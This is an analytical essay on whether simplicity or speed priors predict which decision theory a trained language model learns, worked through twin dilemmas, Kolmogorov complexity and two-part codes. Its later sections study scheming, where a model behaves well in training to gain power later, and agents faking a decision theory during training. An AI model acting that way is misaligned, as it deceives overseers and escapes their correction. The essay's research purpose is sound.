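# Limits of description-length arguments about learned decision procedures

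## The claim that training favours the simplest decision procedure

A decision theory is a rule for ranking the acts open to an agent, given what it believes and wants. The main theories agree about nearly every ordinary choice, but they disagree when an act is evidence about something it does not cause, such as what a copy of the agent is doing in another room. Philosophers have argued about such cases since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and for most of that time they asked which theory a rational person should follow.

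A decision procedure is the rule or computation by which a system turns beliefs and goals into a choice. A language model acquires its procedure through training, not from hand-written rules. Some people argue that they can predict this procedure, because training tends to find the simplest or fastest one that fits the data. If they are right, anyone who knows which decision theory gives the shortest or fastest procedure can predict how a trained AI will reason about agents that resemble it.

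### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one language model, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same prompt, must each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a write-up of an experiment on the language model Kimi K2.6. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the copy whose choice is shown on the left.

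| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 / +1 | −1 / +2 |
| Defect | +2 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

Cooperating amounts to paying one point so that the other copy gets two.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Let p be the probability that the other copy cooperates. Cooperating then brings 2p − 1 points on average and defecting brings 2p, so defecting is one point better whatever p is. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the procedure behind this calculation in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. The agent draws a causal graph of its situation, finds the node for its own act, cuts the arrows leading into that node, sets the node to the act being evaluated and traces the consequences. The cut removes the link between the act and the shared weights that produced it, so p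 is the same for both acts.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) makes no cut and recommends the act that, taken as evidence, makes good outcomes most likely. Let q be the probability that the other copy does whatever this one does. Cooperating is then worth 2q − 1 points and defecting 2 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above three quarters. For two deterministic copies with identical inputs, q is 1, so cooperating is worth one point and defecting is worth none. If q is 90 per cent, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2.

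Language models choose their words partly at random, which complicates the usual claim that EDT cooperates with copies. Two copies have the same probability of cooperating but can still act differently. According to the Kimi write-up, one copy's act is evidence about the other's only to the extent that the model is uncertain what that shared probability is. If the model has measured its cooperation rate exactly, its own act provides no further evidence about the copy's, and EDT recommends defecting. If it treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the probability q that the copy acts the same way is two thirds, which is still too low for EDT to recommend cooperating. Under the Jeffreys prior, a standard U-shaped distribution that puts more weight on the extremes, q is exactly three quarters and EDT is indifferent.

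Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends choosing as if one were setting the output of a computation everywhere it runs. Both copies run the same computation, so they can only both cooperate or both defect, and FDT cooperates. FDT is the least well specified of the theories. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* says that FDT depends on a logical connection between two agents' choices, and concedes that without a clear formalisation nobody can say for certain how the connection extends to near-copies.

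EDT and FDT recommend different actions in a blackmail problem described by Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer can predict an agent perfectly and knows whether a scandal is about to cost that agent $150 million. The blackmailer sends a letter explaining the scheme and demanding $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. EDT pays because, once the agent has the letter, paying means there is no scandal. CDT refuses because paying cannot affect whether there is a scandal. FDT also refuses, because a rule of paying would prevent no scandals and would cost $100 million nearly every time. An agent that cooperates with its twin might therefore be following either EDT or FDT, and an agent that refuses to pay the blackmailer might be following either CDT or FDT.

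These are all Newcomb-like problems, in which an act is evidence about something it does not cause, such as a prediction or a copy's choice. In the original puzzle, a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Isaacs and Levinstein give the standard verdicts in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains $1 million. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is inside and two boxes hold more than one. Defecting against a twin is equivalent to taking the second box, with the twin in the predictor's place.

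Philosophers have not settled which theory is correct, and CDT has a good deal of academic support. A forecast of what training produces can leave that question open, but it does need the theories to be comparable. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses all three within one causal framework. Two agents could therefore share the same model of the world and differ only in the operation they perform on it when they choose.

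Developers already run many copies of one model together as teams of agents, so the difference could show up in practice. The Kimi write-up suggests that "multiagent turf wars" may be more likely between CDT agents, but also that misaligned models which follow CDT might find some strategies for taking power harder to carry out, so it is not obvious which theory a developer should hope for. A more speculative reason to care is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld introduced in 2017 in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes ECL as cooperation between similar agents with different values in causally disconnected parts of a large universe. Each agent's cooperation is evidence that the others cooperate too, and all of them gain. ECL requires agents to treat their own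 choices as evidence about others, so a strict follower of CDT has little reason to join. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL gives humans or early AIs any usable direction, even if they do reason this way.

### Short programs, fast programs and trained networks

The description length of a thing is the number of bits needed to specify it in a chosen language. For a program, it is the program's length in some reference programming language. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that gives more weight to things with shorter descriptions. The standard version gives a program of L bits a weight of 2 to the power of minus L, which is the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each of its bits. A program that is one bit shorter than another therefore gets twice the weight, and one that is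 twenty bits shorter gets about a million times as much. If training followed a simplicity prior, a tiny difference in length between two decision procedures would be enough to decide which one a network learns.

A program's description length doesn't measure how long it takes to run. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post about what kinds of program training finds, gives the example of bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until the items are in order. Bogosort may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. A speed prior is a probability distribution over programs that penalises running time as well as length, commonly by counting each doubling of running time as one more bit of length. Under this rule, bogosort's shuffles add about 22 bits for a list of ten items, and far more for longer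 lists.

Neither prior describes how people train neural networks. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not compute the length of any program. The network starts with random weights. The training program runs the network on a small batch of examples, computes how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong. It repeats these steps many times.

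A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and these can behave quite differently on inputs that the data did not cover. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process more likely to reach one solution than another that fits the data equally well. The network's architecture, its starting weights and the rule for updating them all contribute to this bias. A simplicity prior and a speed prior are two hypotheses about what the inductive bias of SGD is.

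### The argument, step by step

The argument about decision theories comes from an older one about whether networks will learn to search for good plans at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that training tends to favour less complex algorithms, and that a program that searches for a good action when it needs one is a compressed substitute for a long list of memorised responses. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* quotes this passage, along with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who goes further and thinks compactness can probably rule out a network that consists only of habits triggered by particular situations.

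In decision theory, this reasoning is used to rank the rules that such a searching program might use. In a comment on the post *FDT in an Evolutionary Environment*, jacob_cannell writes that EDT just picks the option with the best predicted outcome, so "why would you ever impose this additional constraint of physical causality?" The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers some support for pen-and-paper calculation, since it lists an often simpler way of computing expected utilities among EDT's advantages. Others have guessed that CDT would be much easier to implement. With either ranking, getting to a forecast takes four steps, and each depends on an assumption.

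1. Several decision procedures fit the training data equally well. This assumes that training seldom rewards one of them over the others. For most tasks that is plausible, because CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same act when nothing in the situation predicts or copies the agent. It fails if copies play against each other during training and the reward scheme itself favours defection, as it did in the Kimi experiment.

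2. One of these procedures is shorter, or faster, than the rest. This assumes a language in which to measure them, and a ranking that survives a change of language. It also assumes that one can measure the procedure apart from the world model, the part of a system that represents how things are and what would follow from what. EDT's rule may look short only because the world model does the hard work of supplying the right conditional probabilities.

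3. Training favours short or fast procedures. This assumes that SGD's inductive bias resembles a simplicity prior or a speed prior, and that what SGD treats as simple is the same thing that made one decision theory look simple on paper. Speed needs a further assumption about mechanism. Slow reasoning might cost a system reward, or SGD might lean towards fast computations whatever the reward, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the other.

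4. So training produces the shortest or fastest procedure, and the AI uses it when it meets a copy of itself. This assumes that there is one procedure to be learned. A network might instead hold a collection of contextual heuristics, learned responses that each apply in some situations and do not derive from a general rule. It could have one habit for philosophy puzzles and another for setting prices, and then no single rule would be there for a prior to favour.

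*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the assumption that SGD favours the simplest procedure. A network's designers fix in advance how many operations it performs on each input and how much memory it has for intermediate results. The post argues that, within those limits, a short program that searches through options uses operations less effectively than a longer, more direct program, and that SGD does not select for short descriptions nearly strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage. It allows an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where no method is more efficient than search. The post concerns search in general, but if it is right, advocates of the decision-theory argument cannot simply assume that training favours short descriptions.

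Most of the dispute over these steps took place in discussions of scheming, which means behaving well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer and an honest model look the same throughout training, so *How likely is deceptive alignment?* concludes that predicting which one training will produce requires studying the inductive biases of the training process. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith examines the claim that those biases favour schemers because schemers are simpler, and complains that discussion of the matter is often "problematically vague" about what simplicity is. A related dispute concerns whether the sheer number of possible schemers makes training likely to produce one.

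The premises about SGD are the same in the debates about scheming and decision theory, but the models being compared differ in another way. A schemer and an honest model have different goals, while a CDT agent and an EDT agent may have exactly the same goals and differ in how they get from beliefs to an act. Scheming also has an obvious speed disadvantage, because a schemer must use some of its reasoning to think about the training process and how to get through it. Nobody has identified an equally clear disadvantage that applies to EDT but not CDT, or to CDT but not EDT.

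### What a model's decision theory might be

A model's "decision theory" can mean the theory it endorses when asked, the choices it makes, or the internal computation that produces those choices. The simplicity argument is about the computation, since only a computation has a length or a running time. Nearly all the evidence from language models concerns what they endorse and what they choose.

In the first step of its training on twin dilemmas, Kimi K2.6 answered a prompt about two market stalls. Each vendor must hold the standard price or slash it, and the other vendor is another instance of the same model reading the same sheet. The response first gives the causal argument that slashing is better whatever the other vendor does. It then gives the argument that an identical model will presumably reach an identical answer, returns to the causal argument, and switches several more times. It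 also includes a remark that puzzles of this sort are usually designed to elicit cooperation. The final answer is to hold the price. EDT (on most assumptions about the other vendor) and FDT would make the same choice, but the text contains an argument for each side and a guess about what the puzzle's author wants, and it doesn't show which of these led to the answer. The written reasoning is also not the same thing as the computation in the network that generated it.

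An agent's choices are weak evidence about its computation, for the reasons given in the discussion of payoffs. EDT and FDT both cooperate with an exact twin, and an EDT agent that knows its own cooperation rate defects just as a CDT agent does. Research on goals has run into a similar difficulty. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes behavioural definitions from mechanistic ones, which are based on what happens inside the agent, and finds problems with the behavioural ones.

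Endorsements are also hard to interpret. One reader of the Kimi write-up objects that a model asked for its favourite theory says what it expects the user to want, and that a user who merely mentions FDT probably favours it. A model can also know a theory without holding it. DTBench, a set of 537 questions about Newcomb-like problems, tests knowledge and attitudes separately. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions test whether a model can reason correctly about such problems, and the other 130 ask about its attitudes and have no objectively correct answers.

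A model could even deliberately make choices that fit one decision theory while reasoning according to another. Mallen, in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, grants that an agent could "fake CDT" during training, as it might fake good values. He does not expect this from a system that cares only about reward in the current episode, because such a system has no reason to protect its decision theory from being trained away. An agent with longer-range aims might have such a reason, and its record in training would look the same.

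## How to measure the length of a decision procedure

The forecast depends on one decision procedure being shorter than its rivals, but people who make it usually estimate the length without measuring it. EDT looks short because it only has to pick the act with the best predicted outcome. Measuring its length in bits requires choosing what to count, which language to use, and how much of the agent belongs to the procedure. Each choice can change which procedure is shorter.

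### Code, parameters and prior probability

Carlsmith finds that people use "simplicity" to mean quite different things. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose arguments about scheming Carlsmith examines, uses it to mean the length of the code needed to rewrite a network's algorithm in a language like Python. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity". It is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a chosen language that produces a given output.

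No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program could measure the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. But that longer program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits. So we can show that a procedure is short by writing it down, but there is no general way to show that no shorter version exists. If someone writes EDT in 40 lines and CDT in 50, those lengths are only upper limits, and the shortest version of CDT might be shorter than the shortest version of EDT.

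Carlsmith also points out that people who talk this way assume the Python version would be more abstract than the network, rather than a copy that lists every weight. That assumption may be false if the network's choices come from a tangle of learned habits.

He mostly works with what he calls parameter simplicity instead. By this measure, an algorithm is simpler if a network needs fewer weights to encode it. SGD has a limited number of weights to use, and counting them doesn't require translating the algorithm into a programming language. He leaves open how to count them, which also requires conventions. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model with about seven billion weights on mathematical word problems, using reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its accuracy rose from 76 to 91 per cent, although only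 13 numbers (26 bytes, or 208 bits) were allowed to change. LoRA, a popular method for making small updates, has to train at least three million numbers in a model of similar size. Thirteen numbers are enough because each one scales a fixed random pattern of changes, which acts on directions that are already prominent in the model's weights. A similar improvement can therefore count as 13 parameters or as millions, depending on the coordinates used to describe it.

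Carlsmith warns against a further usage, "trivial simplicity", where "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". Suppose a detective thinks that each of a thousand townspeople is equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" is then simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because it starts with a probability of about a half and takes only one bit of evidence to establish. The detective learns nothing about the murderer by calling it simpler. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that things that score as simple on some independent measure tend to be the likely ones. Someone who argues that training favours EDT because EDT is simple also needs an independent measure, because calling EDT simple adds nothing if it means only that most successful networks would be EDT agents.

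The two meanings are easy to confuse because any probability distribution can serve as a measure of length. Bédard's example is a horse race. To report the results of many races in as few bits as possible, one gives short codewords to the horses that win often. A horse with a one-in-two chance of winning gets one bit, and a horse with a one-in-64 chance gets six. In general, an outcome with probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits, so the likely winners are always "short", whatever the race.

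Carlsmith suspects something similar of the Levin bound, a theorem that some people cite to explain why networks tend to learn simple functions. Under the bound, random weights implement a given function with probability at most about 2^(-K), where K is the function's complexity. According to one summary he read, a function counts as simple precisely because random weights often implement it. He adds that Mingard, who uses the bound to explain experimental results, considers it non-trivial. He also notes that the experiments use independent measures of complexity, and they seem more interesting to him than the bound.

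*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) builds a horse-race code for neural networks and compares it with an independent measure. The code length of a behaviour is minus the logarithm of the fraction of weight settings, within some allowed range, that reproduce the behaviour to within a small error. If a behaviour tolerates imprecise weights, more settings reproduce it, so it gets a shorter code and counts as simple "according to the model's own implicit bias". Random weights therefore favour behaviours with short codes by construction.

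The measure is useful because one can estimate how fast the volume shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. Urdshals and colleagues did this for the Pythia language models, up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimated complexity tended to be harder to compress. When compression meant storing each weight with fewer bits, the relation was linear over much of training. Parameter simplicity can therefore be measured, at least for a whole network. To measure the share that belongs to a decision procedure, one would need networks that differ in their procedure and in little else.

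### Changing the language

People who measure length in code usually defend their choice of language with the invariance theorem. Write L_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x in language U, and L_V(x) for the same thing in language V. Suppose each language can run the other's programs once it has a fixed interpreter in front of them. Then there is a constant c such that, for every x,

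|L_U(x) − L_V(x)| ≤ c

Bédard's proof uses an interpreter for V written in U, which has a fixed length. Any V program with this interpreter in front of it runs in U, so the shortest program for x in U is at most as long as the shortest one in V plus the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

Suppose CDT is g bits longer than EDT in U. Switching to V can lengthen EDT by up to c bits and shorten CDT by up to c bits, so the theorem guarantees only that the gap in V lies between g − 2c and g + 2c. If g is less than 2c, that range includes negative numbers, and CDT may be the shorter procedure in V.

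One can build a language that reverses which of two procedures is shorter. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how, by keeping the old language except that one very short program now runs a long program of one's choice. Suppose EDT takes 400 bits in language U and CDT takes 430. Let V be a language in which a program starting with 0 runs CDT, and a program starting with 1 runs the rest of its bits in U. In V, CDT takes one bit and EDT takes 401. V is still a usable language, and everything other than CDT takes one bit more in it than in U.

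Nobody would choose V for an honest comparison, and a defender can reply that natural languages disagree much less. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes a passage in which Kolmogorov supposes that reasonable languages will give estimates within hundreds of bits of each other, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* is as good as unique. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016), however, warns that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large. Even if Kolmogorov was right, a disagreement of hundreds of bits matters far more for a decision rule than for a long novel. The formulas for EDT and CDT differ by a few symbols, perhaps a few dozen bits, which is less than the disagreement between languages.

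The constant matters just as much when the agent is large, because a simplicity prior depends on absolute differences in length. If two languages differ by 300 bits in how much longer they make CDT than EDT, the odds they give differ by a factor of 2^300, however long the rest of the agent is. Bédard treats the constant as irrelevant for long enough strings, which is fair if one cares about proportions, since 300 bits are a negligible fraction of a trillion. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, observe that the constant becomes negligible as the data become more complex. That helps when the data can distinguish the hypotheses, but the forecast assumes that EDT and CDT fit the training data equally well, in which case no amount of data will outweigh the choice of language.

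Carlsmith says he doesn't know when such constants matter. He suspects that many people tacitly believe in "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is objective and that all the measures roughly track it. He grants that the measures often agree, but doesn't want to assume that simplicity realism is true.

A better reply for the defender is to measure length in the network's own weights. The defender still has to choose a prior, because, as Shaw and colleagues note, one can put any prior over a network's weights and each gives a different measure of length. The distribution used to initialize the weights is at least a natural candidate. But the defender can then no longer compare two procedures on paper, because nobody can tell from their formulas how many bits each would take in the weights of a transformer.

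### Conditioning and intervening

Comparing the formulas still shows which parts of each theory add to its description length. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider an agent that takes an act a and then sees an outcome e, which it values at u(e). The outcome may also depend on a hidden state s, such as what a predictor has put in a box. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act with the highest sum of outcome values, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ in which probability they use.

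EDT: maximise Σₑ P(e | a) u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

CDT: maximise Σₑ P(e | do(a)) u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s)

P(e | a) is the probability of the outcome e given that the agent does a. P(e | do(a)) is the probability of e after CDT's cut in the causal graph, as if something outside the graph had set the act to a. The expanded versions differ only in the last factor, because an EDT agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state on its own act and a CDT agent does not.

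Even comparing the notation gives conflicting results about length. EDT looks simpler if these probabilities are taken as given, because P(e | a) is shorter than P(e | do(a)). But if the hidden state is written out, CDT looks simpler, because it has P(s) where EDT has P(s | a).

Everitt and colleagues discuss a problem that illustrates the difference. A certain parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and does not cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. Suppose petting has a utility of 1 and having the parasite has a utility of −10. Suppose also that a survey of people in this situation gives the following shares.

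| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Pets the kitten | 16% | 32% |
| Declines | 4% | 48% |

An EDT agent can decide using only this table. A third of those who pet the kitten have the parasite (16 out of 48), compared with one in thirteen of those who decline (4 out of 52). Petting is worth 1 − 10/3, or about −2.3, and declining is worth about −0.8, so the agent declines.

A CDT agent cannot evaluate its formula until it knows which way the causation runs, and the survey table might be the same either way. If petting transmits the parasite, the agent should use the same probabilities as the EDT agent, one third and one thirteenth. If petting is only a symptom of infection, the agent should use the overall infection rate of 20 per cent for both acts. Petting is then worth −1 and declining −2, so it pets the kitten. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that the do-operator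 is defined only for a distribution that comes with a causal graph.

So EDT is shorter when only a joint distribution, such as the table, is given. jacob_cannell seems to have had this situation in mind in the comment on *FDT in an Evolutionary Environment*, where causality appears as an added constraint. For a small problem, the causal information adds little length. If the distribution covers ten variables, has no hidden causes outside them and rules out no combination of values, it is enough to list the variables in causal order. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, so the list takes at most 22 bits. An agent that acts in the world at large needs causal knowledge about far more than ten variables.

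MacDermott and colleagues describe the same gap in terms of evidence. One can estimate what EDT needs by watching similar agents face the problem and recording what they do and what they get. Estimating what CDT needs would in principle require a randomised experiment that assigns acts to similar agents from outside, so that no predictor could have foreseen the assignment.

Suppose instead that the agent has a simulator that takes an act as input and returns an outcome, while everything else, including other agents, carries on as it would have anyway. The model inside a chess program is roughly like this. In the kitten problem, the simulator would return an infection 20 per cent of the time, whichever act it was given. The CDT agent only has to simulate both acts and choose the better one.

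This time the EDT agent needs information that the simulator doesn't provide. By Bayes' theorem, P(s | a) equals P(a | s) P(s) / P(a), so the agent has to know P(a | s), the rates at which infected and uninfected people pet kittens, which are 80 and 40 per cent in the table. These rates amount to a model of the agent's own behaviour, which the simulator lacks because it takes the act as an input and doesn't have to predict it. Against a twin, the agent would need to know that the other player runs the same weights and so will probably do the same thing. Everitt and colleagues also require the self-model to give every available act a probability above zero, since an agent that is certain it will decline cannot condition on petting. CDT is therefore shorter when the simulator holds other agents fixed.

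jonasmoss, in *jonasmoss's shortform*, rejects EDT partly for this reason. The effect of an act ought to be enough to decide on it, he argues, yet EDT also demands a distribution over acts and outcomes, and for an act that nobody has ever taken there is no obvious distribution to use. One reply to the post is that a distribution can cover acts that no one has taken. That is true, and language models give probabilities to new sentences all the time. But the distribution still has to come from somewhere, and its bits count.

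### Length given a world model

Everitt and colleagues point out that EDT and CDT both fit an older template, which they take from Leonard Savage. The agent has a function that takes an act and returns probabilities for the outcomes, and it picks the act with the highest expected value. The agent follows EDT if the function returns P(e | a) and CDT if it returns P(e | do(a)). The rule for choosing is written identically in both cases, and the theories differ only in the function, which most people would call part of the world model.

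Information theorists have a notion that fits this situation. The conditional complexity of x given y, written C(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can consult y for free. Bédard's chain rule says that, apart from a small error term, describing two things together costs as much as describing one of them and then the other given the first. For a world model W and a decision rule R,

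C(W, R) ≈ C(W) + C(R | W)

"EDT is simpler than CDT" could be a claim about the last term or about the whole sum. If it is about the last term, neither is simpler in general, because the kitten problem gives opposite rankings for two different choices of W. If it is about the whole sum, the answer depends on what world model training would build anyway. If the training tasks reward accurate predictions about interventions, the network already has the causal knowledge CDT needs, so using CDT adds no length for that knowledge. The same is true of EDT and its self-model if the tasks reward modelling other agents that resemble the network.

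Today's language models may favour EDT here. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops agents that model themselves as part of their environment, and bases them on a form of EDT, partly because current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and "do not easily allow for causal intervention". This is a good reason to choose EDT when connecting a decision rule to an existing predictor. It is weaker evidence that a model later trained as an agent will use EDT, because that training can add causal knowledge. The learned probabilities also may not apply to the model itself. A model can learn from human writing how often people who pet kittens have parasites, but to use that fact as EDT requires, it would have to count itself among those people.

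FDT's length is even harder to measure. MacDermott and colleagues write FDT as an intervention on the agent's decision rule, in a model of what would follow logically if the rule were different. They concede that no one can yet say how an agent could find the probabilities in such a model, even in principle. Any length quoted for FDT is therefore the length of a particular stand-in. MacDermott and colleagues suggest one, a version of EDT that chooses a whole policy before seeing any evidence. Like ordinary EDT, it needs only associations.

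### Fifty bits out of a trillion

Suppose that a network's world model contains whatever either theory needs. Carlsmith considers the equivalent case for goals and asks how much shorter a schemer's goal could be than an honest model's. He imagines a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as honesty and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Honesty then takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would need 999,999 fewer, a saving of about a millionth of the model.

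The real saving is smaller, because a schemer must also understand honesty to fake it, so every candidate needs the concept in its world model. According to Carlsmith, candidates can differ only in how many bits they need to "point at" a concept, that is, to make that concept rather than another guide the model's behaviour. In his example of a numbered database, pleasure is entry 15, whose address takes 4 bits, and *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, is entry 125,355, whose address takes 17 bits.

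To bound the difference, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion. A 50-bit address is enough to distinguish them all, so pointing to an average concept need not take more than 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, one part in twenty billion of the model. Carlsmith does not rely on the database picture and expects a careful version of the argument to get tricky, but he concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

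For decision theories, the same reasoning gives an even smaller number. A network that can already compute both P(e | a) and P(e | do(a)) needs only a one-bit pointer to select one of them. The pointer is one bit long whichever it selects, so there might be no difference in length at all. This assumes that the network has a separate place for its decision rule and that both routines already exist. A model can have learned all the textbook material on CDT without having any machinery that computes the effects of its own acts, and building that machinery would take more bits than a pointer.

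Morris and colleagues changed a capable model's behaviour by training only 13 numbers, which gives some idea of how short such a change can be. They measured this on mathematics, not decision theory. With the same 13 numbers, supervised training (imitating worked examples) reached only 83 per cent, and in general it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. So the number of parameters a change seems to need depends on the training method as well as the behaviour.

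Carlsmith's 50 bits are a negligible share of the model, which is a reason to ignore simplicity. But under a strict simplicity prior, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is 2^50 (about a million billion) times as likely, which nearly settles the question.

People who call the difference negligible assume that simplicity matters because parameters are scarce. On this view, which Carlsmith finds the most compelling, an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other work that earns reward. The benefit then depends on what the spare parameters can do elsewhere, and 50 parameters in a trillion can do almost nothing. Almost any real difference in performance between the two models would outweigh it. This view also assumes that SGD favors short descriptions only to the extent that they increase reward.

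Odds of 2^50 require assuming that training selects networks with probability proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length. Carlsmith interprets Hubinger as assuming something like this, but does not take it for granted himself. The volume measure of Urdshals and colleagues shows when the assumption would hold. If one goal required 50 more bits of precision in the weights than another, it would fill a region 2^50 times smaller, and weights drawn at random would land there 2^50 times less often. But SGD does not draw weights at random, and a 50-bit address in an imaginary database may not correspond to 50 bits of precision in the weights.

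Suppose the probability that training produces a procedure of length L bits is proportional to 2^(−βL), where β measures how strongly training favors shorter procedures. If β is 1, a procedure that is 50 bits shorter is favored by about a million billion to one. If β is 0.1, the odds are 32 to one, and if β is 0.01, they are about 1.4 to one, which hardly matters. Experiments suggesting that networks are biased toward simple functions are a reason to think β is above zero. But a forecast about decision theories also requires the size of β, which an estimate of length does not provide.

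### Length against training data

Grant the strict prior for the sake of argument. Length still has to compete with whatever the training data have to contribute. Shaw and colleagues use what is called a two-part code, in which the total cost of a hypothesis h is the number of bits that describe h plus the number of bits that describe the data with the help of h:

total = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(data | h)

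The hypothesis with the smallest total is also the most probable one given the data. For two decision procedures A and B, with lengths L_A and L_B, this gives the posterior odds:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = 2^(L_B − L_A) × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

Suppose A is ten bits shorter than B, so that the odds before training are 1,024 to one in favour of A. Training then includes ten decisions in which B is twice as likely as A to produce the act that the data favour, perhaps because B always produces it and A produces it half the time. Each decision halves the odds in favour of A, so after ten the odds are even. After another ten such decisions, they are 1,024 to one in favour of B.

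Much weaker pressure has the same effect if it lasts longer. If B is only 1 per cent more likely than A to produce the favoured act, about 700 decisions cancel a ten-bit advantage and about 3,500 cancel Carlsmith's 50 bits. Those are small numbers for a modern training run. Under this formula, length decides between the two procedures only if the data almost never distinguish them or favour each equally.

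EDT and CDT might meet that condition. They can disagree only when an act is evidence about something it does not cause, such as a parasite or a twin's choice, and training may seldom include such cases. But the argument then depends entirely on L_B − L_A, whose sign depends on the language and the world model. A few dozen training games between copies, with a reward scheme that consistently favours one theory, could matter more than any difference in length proposed so far.

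The formula describes an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and SGD may not behave like one even when its objective is the total code length itself. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They first set a transformer's weights by hand. This solution took about 870 bits by their measure and was right on every test string, including strings longer than any in the training set. They then trained the same network from random weights to minimise a version of the two-part total, which directly favours short descriptions. Gradient descent did not find the short solution. The trained network fitted the training set perfectly, but it took 2.8 million bits by the same measure, more than 3,000 times as many as the hand-set solution. It was right on only 60 per cent of the harder test strings, where guessing would get about half.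 Gradient descent may do better on other tasks, because parity is notoriously difficult for transformers.

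## Whether counting possible models tells us which one training finds

Some forecasts of what training produces rely on how many possible models have a property, instead of how short the models' descriptions are. A counting argument infers that training will probably produce a property because more of the possible models have it. For example, if most of the networks that fit the training data were evidential reasoners, someone might expect the trained network to be one too. Researchers have debated this kind of inference mainly in connection with scheming, where one side thinks that models that scheme vastly outnumber those that don't.

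### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Carlsmith sets out the counting argument for scheming roughly as follows.

1. A model that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, or something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-range goal. It might want the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, or staples, or happiness. Whichever it wants, it collects coins in training so that it can gain power later.
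3. So among the possible models that get high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that scheming would work as a strategy, which Carlsmith discusses separately. He calls the direct move from step 3 to step 4 the "strict counting argument" and doesn't endorse it. The move would make sense if SGD were equally likely to end at any individual model that gets high reward. But schemers as a class differ from other models, and that difference might make SGD more or less likely to produce any given schemer.

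He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one and he picks at random, he is ten times as likely to have eaten Chinese food as Mexican. If he chooses by cuisine and we don't know which he prefers, the number of restaurants is a much weaker guide.

Carlsmith thinks counting arguments often go wrong by ignoring how much selection takes place. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories still build cars. He imagines that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal. If each step of SGD can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million steps. This argument works only if training favours non-schemers for some reason, such as the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

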